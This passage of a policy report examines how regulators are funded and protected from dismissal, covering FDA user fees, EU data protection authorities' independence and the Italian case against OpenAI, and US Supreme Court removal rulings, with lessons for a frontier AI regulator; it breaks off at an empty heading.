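Congress would also have to decide who pays for a federal AI regulator. For medicines, it chose to charge the industry. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug can be sold in the United States, charge companies for reviewing their applications. Critics had complained since the 1970s that these reviews took too long. The fees would pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA would promise to meet review deadlines.

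### What companies pay and what they get

A company pays one fee when it applies for approval and another every year for each approved product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In 2024 an application with clinical data cost about $4.05 million, and the yearly fee was about $417,000 per product. The yearly fees bring in 80 per cent of the fee revenue.

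These fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve any particular drug. Companies pay the application fee when they submit, whatever the FDA decides. An approved drug also brings in a yearly fee, but the law sets the total the FDA can collect ($1.15 billion for 2023, adjusted each year for inflation and workload). Approving another drug therefore mostly lowers the fee on each of the others slightly.

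The FDA commits to deciding on 90 per cent of applications within a set time. The limit for standard drugs was originally 12 months and has been 10 months since 1997. The limit is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, and a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. But if the agency kept missing the deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff.

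The FDA's authority to charge fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry and sets them out in a commitment letter. Patient groups, consumer groups and academics can comment, but Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

The FDA also cannot collect or use the fees if Congress's own funding for drug review falls below a benchmark that rises with inflation. This stops Congress from replacing taxpayers' money with industry money, but it lets fees pay for nearly all the growth in spending on drug review. Fees covered 7 per cent of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993 and 75 per cent in 2023. Across the whole FDA, which also oversees food and tobacco, the share in 2023 was about 46 per cent.

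### What faster reviews were worth

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the Act, with most of that effect coming before 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites higher figures, 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, but the proportional fall is almost the same.

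Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. This figure is an economic benefit converted into life-years, not a count of patients saved. By comparison, they estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound.

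The bound was probably too low, because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had chosen to report to the FDA, and many go unreported. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller on sale from 1999 to 2004. Research on patients of one Californian health provider implied that Vioxx caused at least 88,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, 44 per cent of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, the total loss was more than 600,000 years, about twice the highest estimate of the gains. An FDA official dismissed the heart attack figures as the product of a model based on assumptions, and nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a slower review. Still, one mistake about a widely used drug could outweigh the gains from years of faster approvals.

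### Approvals just before the deadline

In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether deadlines made reviews less careful. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many in each group later had safety problems.

The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. A senior official also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs approved at other times are an unusual comparison group. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had found, but said the FDA's records contained errors too. In his corrected figures, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of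 the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That 15 per cent is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the result.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first showed that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and it dropped sharply afterwards. Before 1992, the chance of approval did not peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 and moved to month 10 when the deadline did.

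They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These estimates adjust for factors including the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

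In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had already disputed the 2008 study on the FDA's side, and Carpenter was defending his own work, so neither was disinterested.

Case difficulty may confound the comparison, since a drug with a doubtful safety record may take longer to review and reach the deadline without anyone rushing. This explanation is less convincing because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should contain many of the hardest cases. The change in timing is well supported. Damage to safety is plausible, but the data are too limited and disputed to quantify it.

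Other research on safety after approval does little to settle the matter. In some earlier comparisons, the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was about the same before and after 1992. According to the trade publication AJMC, a more recent study of 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 found that 23.2 per cent had at least one safety action, such as a withdrawal or a stronger warning. The FDA reviewed all of these drugs under the fee system, so the study has no comparison group of drugs reviewed without fees.

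Public Citizen's *FDA Lax in Evaluating Drugs Approved Through Expedited Pathways, Studies Show* describes research in which drugs from faster approval routes had almost 40 per cent more safety-related label changes than other drugs. Some of those routes also accept less complete evidence, so speed may not explain the difference. Problems can also take years to appear. A study summarised by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group, found that half of all black-box warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years.

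### Dependence, targets and careers

The FDA's reliance on industry fees could make it lenient, but no single drug company has much leverage over it. A company that dislikes a review cannot take its business elsewhere, unlike a factory in Gujarat choosing an auditor or a bond issuer choosing a rating agency. The fee is compulsory, as is the European Union's supervisory fee on large online platforms, and the company must pay it before knowing the result. Each company's fee is also a small part of the total. The drug industry as a whole has more influence, because every five years it negotiates with the FDA over the fees that fund three-quarters of drug review.

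The industry also helps write the targets by which Congress judges the FDA. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, calls itself a "lead industry negotiator" of the latest agreement. Consumer groups met separately with the agency. In April 2026, they heard an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers' access to data (FDA minutes, 2026). In May, at a meeting scheduled for half an hour, officials told patient and consumer groups that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA minutes, 2026).

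Targets of this kind can distort decisions without any favouritism. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is obvious and quickly punished, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to emerge. Their safety comparison also helps to separate the effect of targets from that of payment. Companies paid fees both for drugs approved near the deadline and for those approved at other times, so payment alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups. If the difference is real, it probably comes from the deadlines, which a tax-funded agency could also have.

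The prospect of a job in industry is another possible source of leniency. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The institute argues that higher pay in industry gives officials a reason to please possible employers, but accepts that strict limits on moving to industry can make it hard to hire experts. Gottlieb's move does not show that the prospect of a job changed any FDA decision. Industry fees do not create this incentive, and they could slightly reduce it if they paid for higher FDA salaries.

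### The cuts of 2025 and the current renewal

The FDA underwent staff cuts in 2025 even though it receives industry fees. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that at a negotiating session in February 2026, companies asked why the agency's payroll spending under the fee programme had risen despite the cuts. The question was reasonable, since the companies pay the fees, but it also shows regulated companies examining how their regulator spends its money.

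Fees leave the FDA exposed to the government in other ways. Congress must authorise their collection and spending every year, and the FDA can collect them only if Congress maintains its own funding for the agency. This rule discourages deep cuts, because they would also stop the fees. But if Congress made such a cut anyway, the FDA could lose the industry's three-quarters of its budget as well as part of the taxpayers' quarter.

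The agency's own leaders may also want less money. When the current renewal began in July 2025, Commissioner Marty Makary said he would like lower fees, to make applying easier for small companies and individual inventors (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*).

The FDA and the industry finished their technical talks in May 2026. Their agreement then needed clearance from the health department and the White House budget office, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. In August the FDA published a proposed commitment letter for 2028 to 2032. Eglovitch reported that the letter leaves the review targets for new drugs unchanged, but that some other provisions reflect the Trump administration's priorities, such as promoting domestic research and manufacturing.

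The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027. The current law expires that September, and the FDA would need new legislation to keep collecting fees (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). Congress usually treats the renewal as a bill it has to pass, and adds other changes to FDA policy. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, published a plan for modernising the agency in February 2026. *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (Brossi, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a sign of what Congress may focus on.

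The FDA's fee is still better protected than the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, because changing the FDA's formula takes an act of Congress, while the SEC could cut the board's fee by itself. But neither arrangement stops a government from reducing an agency's staff.

### Fees for an AI regulator

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes funding an AI regulator the way the FDA is funded. Congress would turn the US government's AI testing institute into an independent agency that licenses frontier developers. A company would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies that build applications on licensed models would need separate licences, as would large data centres. Commissioners with staggered terms would run the agency,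 and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats.

ControlAI says that fees from the regulated companies would "align incentives" and ensure "prompt regulatory action". It does not say how large the fees would be or who would set the agency's targets. Drug companies obtained prompt action in exchange for their fees, and the dispute over deadline approvals is a reason to be careful about promising it again. An AI licensing agency would still need some time limit, because otherwise it could hold back useful and safe models indefinitely.

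AI Now is more doubtful about the comparison. The FDA is powerful because a company cannot market a drug without its approval, and most AI products need no such approval. It is also unclear which companies are in the AI market, since even a retailer such as Walmart may develop AI systems for its own use. ControlAI's proposed licence to train a model would partly solve this by adding an approval step before release. It would also cover models that a developer uses internally and never sells.

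AI Now also treats the FDA's funding as a warning. It objects that companies negotiate the fees, receive regular reports on how the FDA uses them, and meet the agency far more often than the public does. An AI regulator would probably also need cloud computing to test models. The main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI products that the regulator would oversee. A levy could pay for the computing, but the regulator might still have to buy it from these companies.

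Negotiated fees could be riskier for AI than for medicines, because a few frontier developers would provide most of the money and each would have more bargaining power than a typical drug company. Congress could keep the compulsory fee but set the targets without negotiating with the companies. It could judge the regulator on how often a second team confirms its test results, as well as on its speed. A yearly charge on each developer would be safer than a charge for each model, which would make the regulator's income depend on how many models companies submit.

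## European data protection authorities: secure tenure required by law

European Union (EU) law gives the heads of Europe's data protection authorities far more job security than the FDA's commissioner, who has never had protection from removal, or members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, who lost theirs in 2010. Data protection authorities check how companies and governments use personal data. They have power over AI developers because developers train their models on text and images that include information about real people.

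### What "complete independence" means

A 1995 EU directive required each member state to set up a data protection authority that acts "with complete independence", but did not define the phrase. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in three judgments.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2010) concerned the data protection authorities that supervised private companies in Germany's federal states. Each state government could influence its authority's decisions and cancel or replace them. Germany argued that an authority only had to be independent of the companies it supervised, and that the government's review was a check on legality. The court accepted that the review was meant to check legality but still ruled against Germany, because a government may have its own reasons to treat a company leniently. It may be the company's business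 partner, want its data for tax or police work, or depend on it for jobs and growth.

The court based its ruling on the risk of government interference and did not require proof that any had occurred. It reasoned that an authority that knows what the government wants may adjust its decisions in advance, which it called "prior compliance". Prior compliance leaves no written instruction, so requiring proof would make the rule almost useless. Because the court relied on risk, the judgment is not evidence that interference was common, or that ending the government's review led to stricter enforcement.

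Germany also argued that democracy requires officials with power over citizens and companies to answer to ministers, who in turn answer to parliament. The court replied that parliament or the government can still appoint an authority's head, legislators can set its powers and demand reports, and judges can review its decisions. Majone gave much the same answer, while the US Supreme Court came closer to Germany's view in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

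In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the court held that Austria's authority was not independent enough, even though its six part-time members served five-year terms and the law barred anyone from giving them instructions. The member who ran the authority's daily business was a federal official whose superior assessed him for promotion. The staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, which the authority was supposed to supervise. The chancellor could also demand information about any part of the authority's work at any time.

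The court pointed out that part-time members rely heavily on their staff. Secure tenure for members therefore does less to protect the authority's independence if the officials who prepare their decisions depend on a minister for promotion. The court said that a state could still fund the authority through a ministry's budget, provided that this did not compromise its independence.

### A Hungarian commissioner loses his post

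In September 2008 András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor. By law, parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and on a few grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a criminal conviction. The governing parties won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and adopted a new constitution, with transitional rules that ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011. The next day a new authority took over his work. The president had appointed its head for nine years on the prime minister's proposal. Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities* notes that Jóri lost his post after investigating the government's controversial uses of data.

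Hungary said it had replaced one type of institution with another and Jóri had refused to lead the new one. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court held that a state may reorganise its authority but must let the person in charge finish the term, unless one of the existing grounds for removal applies. Without that rule, a government could remove an official by abolishing the office and opening a similar one.

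Hungary also argued, more persuasively, that the Commission's reasoning would rule out reappointment, because the hope of a second term or another public job could make an official obedient just as the fear of losing a post could. The Court did not answer this point, and EU law still lets each state decide whether to allow reappointment.

The ruling came less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended. It declared that Hungary had broken EU law but left Hungary to decide how to put this right. Reinstating Jóri would have meant dismissing his successor early, as Hungary had pointed out. The judgment may deter other governments, but it came too late to protect Jóri's work. Gilardi's index also would not have reflected the problem. Hungary's score for length of term would have risen, because the index rates a nine-year term higher than a six-year one.

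### The rules since 2018

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the directive in May 2018. It turned much of the court's reasoning into detailed rules and went further than the court had on budgets.

| | What the GDPR requires | What each state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A transparent procedure | Whether parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints |
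| Term | At least four years | The exact length, and whether a member can serve again |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct, or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job | Who decides whether this has happened |
| Staff | The authority chooses and directs its own staff | Limits on jobs after leaving |
| Money | Enough resources for its tasks, and a separate public budget | How much is enough, and where the money comes from |

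On Gilardi's index, the dismissal rule would score 0.67 out of 1 and a four-year term would score less than 0.6. Funding has the weakest protection, because a requirement for "enough resources" is hard to enforce in court. The EU's AI Office, which oversees frontier developers, is part of the European Commission and has no comparable guarantee.

In 2022 Belgium was considering a draft law that would cut short the terms of its data protection authority's external members and add new grounds for dismissal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, warned in a letter that both changes might break EU law (EDPB, 2022).

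### Did secure authorities enforce more?

Every authority in the EU has had the same basic protection from dismissal since 2018, but enforcement differs enormously. According to the European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR, authorities had imposed about 4.2 billion euros in fines, including 2.8 billion in Ireland, 746 million in Luxembourg, 197 million in Italy and 131 million in France, but only about 200,000 euros in Estonia. Tenure cannot explain these differences, because all the authorities have the same basic protection. Much of the variation comes from where large technology companies have their European headquarters, and nearly all of Luxembourg's total was a single fine on Amazon.

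Comparing fines before and after 2018 also does little to show the effect of secure tenure. The GDPR, which applied from that year, strengthened the authorities' independence, but it also raised the maximum fine to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines would probably have risen even if the rules on tenure had stayed the same.

Lack of money seems to limit many authorities more than the threat of dismissal does. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed 70 officials from authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. A large majority said shortages of money and staff were a major obstacle. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint, including trivial ones, and some officials said this left no capacity to open investigations on their own initiative. They also struggled to match private-sector pay for technical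 experts. An authority in this position will mostly find breaches that somebody complains about, and few people could tell whether an AI developer has trained a model unlawfully.

Officials reported political pressure less often than in FRA's earlier research. This is consistent with secure tenure working, but some of the earlier reports concerned the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had unusual reasons to interfere. A few officials still saw a risk where a ministry that runs large databases of personal data has to approve the authority's budget. FRA did not check what officials told it, and regulators have an interest in saying they need more money.

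ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* reports that, according to the web browser company Brave, only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten specialists examining the technology industry almost two years after the GDPR took effect. Brave also said that authorities hesitated to use their powers because they could not afford to defend their decisions in court. Brave competes with Google, so it has a commercial interest in tougher enforcement. But if Brave is right, a large company can discourage enforcement just by being willing to appeal.

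### Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads any cross-border case. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore leads many of the most important cases in Europe. Other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute if they cannot agree.

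Critics have long called the Irish regulator slow and lenient. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, disputed such criticism and argued that investigations of large companies had to be thorough enough to survive in court. Her office was also expanding, and its budget grew from about 2 million euros in 2014 to 19 million in 2021.

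Other countries' authorities deserve some of the credit for the fines that seem to be Ireland's strong answer to its critics. The Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp 30 to 50 million euros over how it explained its use of data. Other authorities objected, the EDPB told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was 225 million euros. In 2023 Ireland wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but thought a fine would be disproportionate. The EDPB insisted on one, and Meta's fine of 1.2 billion euros makes up more than 40 per cent of Ireland's total fines in the Commission's review.

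These cases show that a regulator with secure tenure can be more lenient than its peers, though they do not show that the companies had captured the Irish regulator, which may simply have had a more cautious view of the law. They also show that a body able to overrule a regulator can matter more than the regulator's tenure. The EDPB could raise a fine that it thought too low, but it had much less power over how quickly the Irish regulator worked. In July 2026 the EDPB discussed letting authorities that receive complaints lend resources to the lead authority (EDPB, 2026).

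Secure tenure also makes the choice of commissioner especially important. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, as one of the country's three data protection commissioners. Her knowledge of how such companies work could make her more effective, but she would be hard to remove if she turned out to favour them.

### The UK's fee on data users

The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU. It funds its data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, mainly through an annual fee on organisations that use personal data. Since February 2025 the fee has ranged from £52 for the smallest organisations to £3,763 for the largest. A frontier developer pays the same as any other large company. More than a million organisations pay, so no company could put pressure on the regulator by withholding its fee. However,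 ministers set the rates, so the regulator's funding is less protected from government pressure than from company pressure.

This funding has not guaranteed that the regulator focuses on technology companies or imposes heavy fines. ITPro reports that around 2020 only 3 per cent of the regulator's 680 staff worked on technology and privacy. In 2020 the regulator fined British Airways £20 million over a data breach, after proposing £183 million. It had considered the airline's arguments and the pandemic's effect on the airline's finances, so the reduction may have been right.

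### What cross-country studies can show

Researchers have also compared regulators beyond data protection. Gilardi and Maggetti found only a weak and uncertain link between formal independence and independence in practice. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, had studied a similar group of Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change in the law, and its place in European networks of regulators seemed to matter more. The EDPB's influence on Irish fines fits the finding about networks.

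*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013) found that regulators with more formal independence also had more actual independence. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, a 2018 study of competition authorities by the same researchers, found that more formal independence went with better decisions, while rules on accountability made no clear difference. The quality of decisions is closer to compliance, but a good decision by a regulator does not show that companies changed what they did.

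It is hard to tell whether the legal protections caused these results. A government that respects regulators is more likely to write strong protections into law, and it would probably have left its regulators alone anyway. A regulator that has already earned respect through good decisions may also persuade legislators to protect it. Actual independence is also hard to measure, because if researchers count how often heads lose their jobs after a change of government, an obedient head who keeps the job looks independent.

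A better test would use protections that an outside body imposed on a reluctant government, as when *Commission v Germany* forced the German states to stop reviewing their data protection authorities' decisions. Researchers could compare enforcement in Germany before and after 2010 with enforcement in countries that did not have to change their laws. They would also need to know whether companies handled data more lawfully, which is much harder to measure than factory pollution.

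### Italy and OpenAI

Italy's parliament elects the four members of the country's data protection authority, the Garante, for seven-year terms. On 20 March 2023, a fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate, but he had no power to dismiss the Garante's members.

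OpenAI restored the service at the end of April. By then it had published more information about how it used personal data in training, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The emergency order had changed a developer's conduct within a month. The Garante was not satisfied with the changes and continued to investigate.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the alleged breaches. According to the Garante, OpenAI had:

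- trained its models without a legal basis for using personal data;
- given people too little information about this;
- failed to check users' ages;
- failed to report the March 2023 breach;
- failed to carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court held that the Garante no longer had the authority to punish OpenAI because Ireland's regulator had taken over as lead authority. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

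OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time of the breach. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days later, shortly before the Italian order, and in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU base. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then, and it sent Ireland only the parts of the case that were continuing. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which every pending case moves to the lead authority when a company establishes a new EU base. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

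The one-stop shop prevents a developer from facing as many as 27 investigations of the same conduct, but it also lets a company influence which authority judges it, even after an investigation has begun. This influence is weaker than what the Gujarat factories had over their auditors. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to choose Ireland, where many technology companies already had offices. Still, secure tenure could not make the Garante's fine valid, because the Garante had no jurisdiction to impose it.

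The allegations remain open, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up. Other national authorities can still take temporary measures in urgent cases, so Italy might be able to restrict a dangerous service again. Any lasting penalty for OpenAI's conduct across Europe would now normally have to start in Ireland.

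## US federal commissions after Trump v. Slaughter

The US Congress can no longer protect most federal regulators from dismissal, whereas European Union law requires governments to protect the heads of data protection authorities. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, for any reason or none. The ruling would almost certainly apply to a federal regulator for frontier AI developers if that regulator could make rules, punish companies or sue them.

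### Humphrey's Executor

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners serving seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a Republican two years into his term, to resign. Humphrey refused, so Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

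In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC held none of the president's executive power, because the commission assisted Congress when it investigated an industry and acted partly as a legislature and partly as a judge when it ruled on unfair competition. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners, and it later created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

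Justice Gorsuch, in his 2026 opinion, described Humphrey as a party loyalist with close links to timber companies that the FTC had investigated. Humphrey had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". He was hardly the neutral expert that defenders of such commissions have in mind. The main practical objection to removal protection is that it can protect officials who want less enforcement, as it did in this case, the leading American one on secure tenure.

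The Court later narrowed the 1935 ruling without overturning it. In 1988 it accepted that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would by then count as executive to some degree. It struck down the removal protections for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2010 and for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

### The two sides in Slaughter

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but he did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A district court ordered her reinstatement under Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), but the Supreme Court suspended the order and later ruled against her 6–3.

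Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. A president cannot enforce every law alone, so other officials use that power on the president's behalf. Roberts reasoned that if the president cannot dismiss them, voters cannot fairly hold the president responsible for what they do. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first government departments and, in his reading, accepted that the president could remove their heads. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues them in federal court. Roberts treated all three as executive powers.

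He also argued that commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss are still subject to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. This concern is reasonable for AI regulators, since Congress sets budgets and can summon officials to hearings. A developer with no influence over the president might still put pressure on a regulator through a friendly committee.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and that the convention that drafted it never discussed the president's power to dismiss. Alexander Hamilton, arguing for ratification, wrote that the Senate would have to consent to dismissals. Since 1887, Congress and presidents of both parties had created commissions whose members were protected from dismissal at will. Sotomayor accepted that officials should answer to the president,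 but argued that Congress could weigh that accountability against continuity, expertise and fairness. She cited Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unlimited power of dismissal would make officials "mere tools and creatures of the president".

In her view, the president already had plenty of influence over the FTC. He could choose its chair, shape its budget and remove a commissioner who neglected the job, and the agency's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. This is a good answer to the charge that commissioners were unaccountable. It also suggests that removal protection affected FTC policy less than either side suggests.

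Her most practical point is that the other protections achieve little if the president can dismiss commissioners at will. The president could then cut long terms short, and could defeat the purpose of the limit of three commissioners per party by dismissing everyone from the other party and leaving their seats empty. By June 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners left.

The justices disagreed about what the Constitution allows, so the case does not show whether companies are more likely to obey commissioners who are protected from removal. The president now controls the rules, prosecutions and internal courts of many agencies at once, and Gorsuch, who joined the majority, doubted that a business out of favour could withstand them all. A company that expects such punishment whether or not it keeps its safety commitments has less reason to keep them.

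### How far the ruling extends

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. It adds that the Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who hold some executive power but work under a superior, usually the head of an agency. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks the ruling also opens the way for challenges to the protection of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

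Job protection for staff matters in AI oversight because whether a breach comes to light would depend much more on the examiners who test models and read internal documents than on the commissioners who vote on it. The European Court of Justice recognised the same problem in Austria, where secure tenure for an authority's members did not make up for staff who depended on the government. Gorsuch noted that in 2026 the administration placed tens of thousands more federal posts in a category that lacks the usual protection from dismissal. The test for that category is whether a job involves policy. An agency could define its safety examiners' jobs to exclude policy work, but the government would have a say in how they are classified.

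### Trump v. Cook

On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Court decided 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while she challenged her dismissal. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Trump tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board.

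The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes three parts of the Court's reasoning. Courts can review whether the president had a legally sufficient cause. A governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. And Congress may protect governors from removal without cause because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation deliberately kept at a distance from politicians.

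The Court left several things undecided:

- It did not rule on whether the alleged fraud happened, or whether it would justify dismissal. The president could try again after giving Cook a proper chance to respond.
- It did not fully define "cause". It rejected the government's suggestion that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would do, and also Cook's narrower definition. The answer depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.
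- It did not settle how much executive power the Federal Reserve can hold while its governors keep their protection. The Federal Reserve supervises banks as well as setting interest rates, and supervision looks much more like the FTC's work.

Congress could not easily extend this exception to an AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for an eighteenth-century predecessor when it considers other agencies, and a regulator of frontier models has none. Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, so the exception might not be secure even for the Federal Reserve.

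Cook's case shows that removal protection is useful when it keeps an official in office while the courts consider her claim. Humphrey's heirs won only money, and the European ruling on András Jóri's removal came too late to protect his work. If Congress protects another official, it should state that a court can keep that person in office during the case, so that a government can't remove a troublesome regulator at once and pay compensation years later.

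### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Sotomayor's list of tasks that Congress had kept apart from party politics begins with nuclear energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company can build and run a reactor, then inspects it. It is a close federal parallel to a licensing agency for frontier AI because its job is to prevent rare disasters and operators need its approval in advance.

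Congress gave the NRC nearly every protection then available. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can come from one party, and the law lists the same three grounds for removing them as for removing FTC commissioners. Most of the NRC's budget comes from compulsory fees on reactor operators and other licence holders.

Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 13 June 2025, although his term ran until 2029. Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden, said that the president had given no cause. This was a year before the Slaughter ruling, while the 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, was still law. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now open to challenge.

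It is much harder to tell whether the dismissal changed any safety decision. Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. But the review had begun a year before Hanson left. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told the NRC to speed up licensing, and an executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Any of these could explain the faster reviews, which are not necessarily less careful.

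A better test would compare how often NRC commissioners overrode serious staff objections before and after June 2025, in cases of similar difficulty. An increase would be evidence of an effect. The test would still miss any objections that staff no longer raised because they expected to lose, the "prior compliance" that worried the European court. Serious reactor accidents are far too rare to show a difference within a few years.

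### The FTC and the AI laboratories

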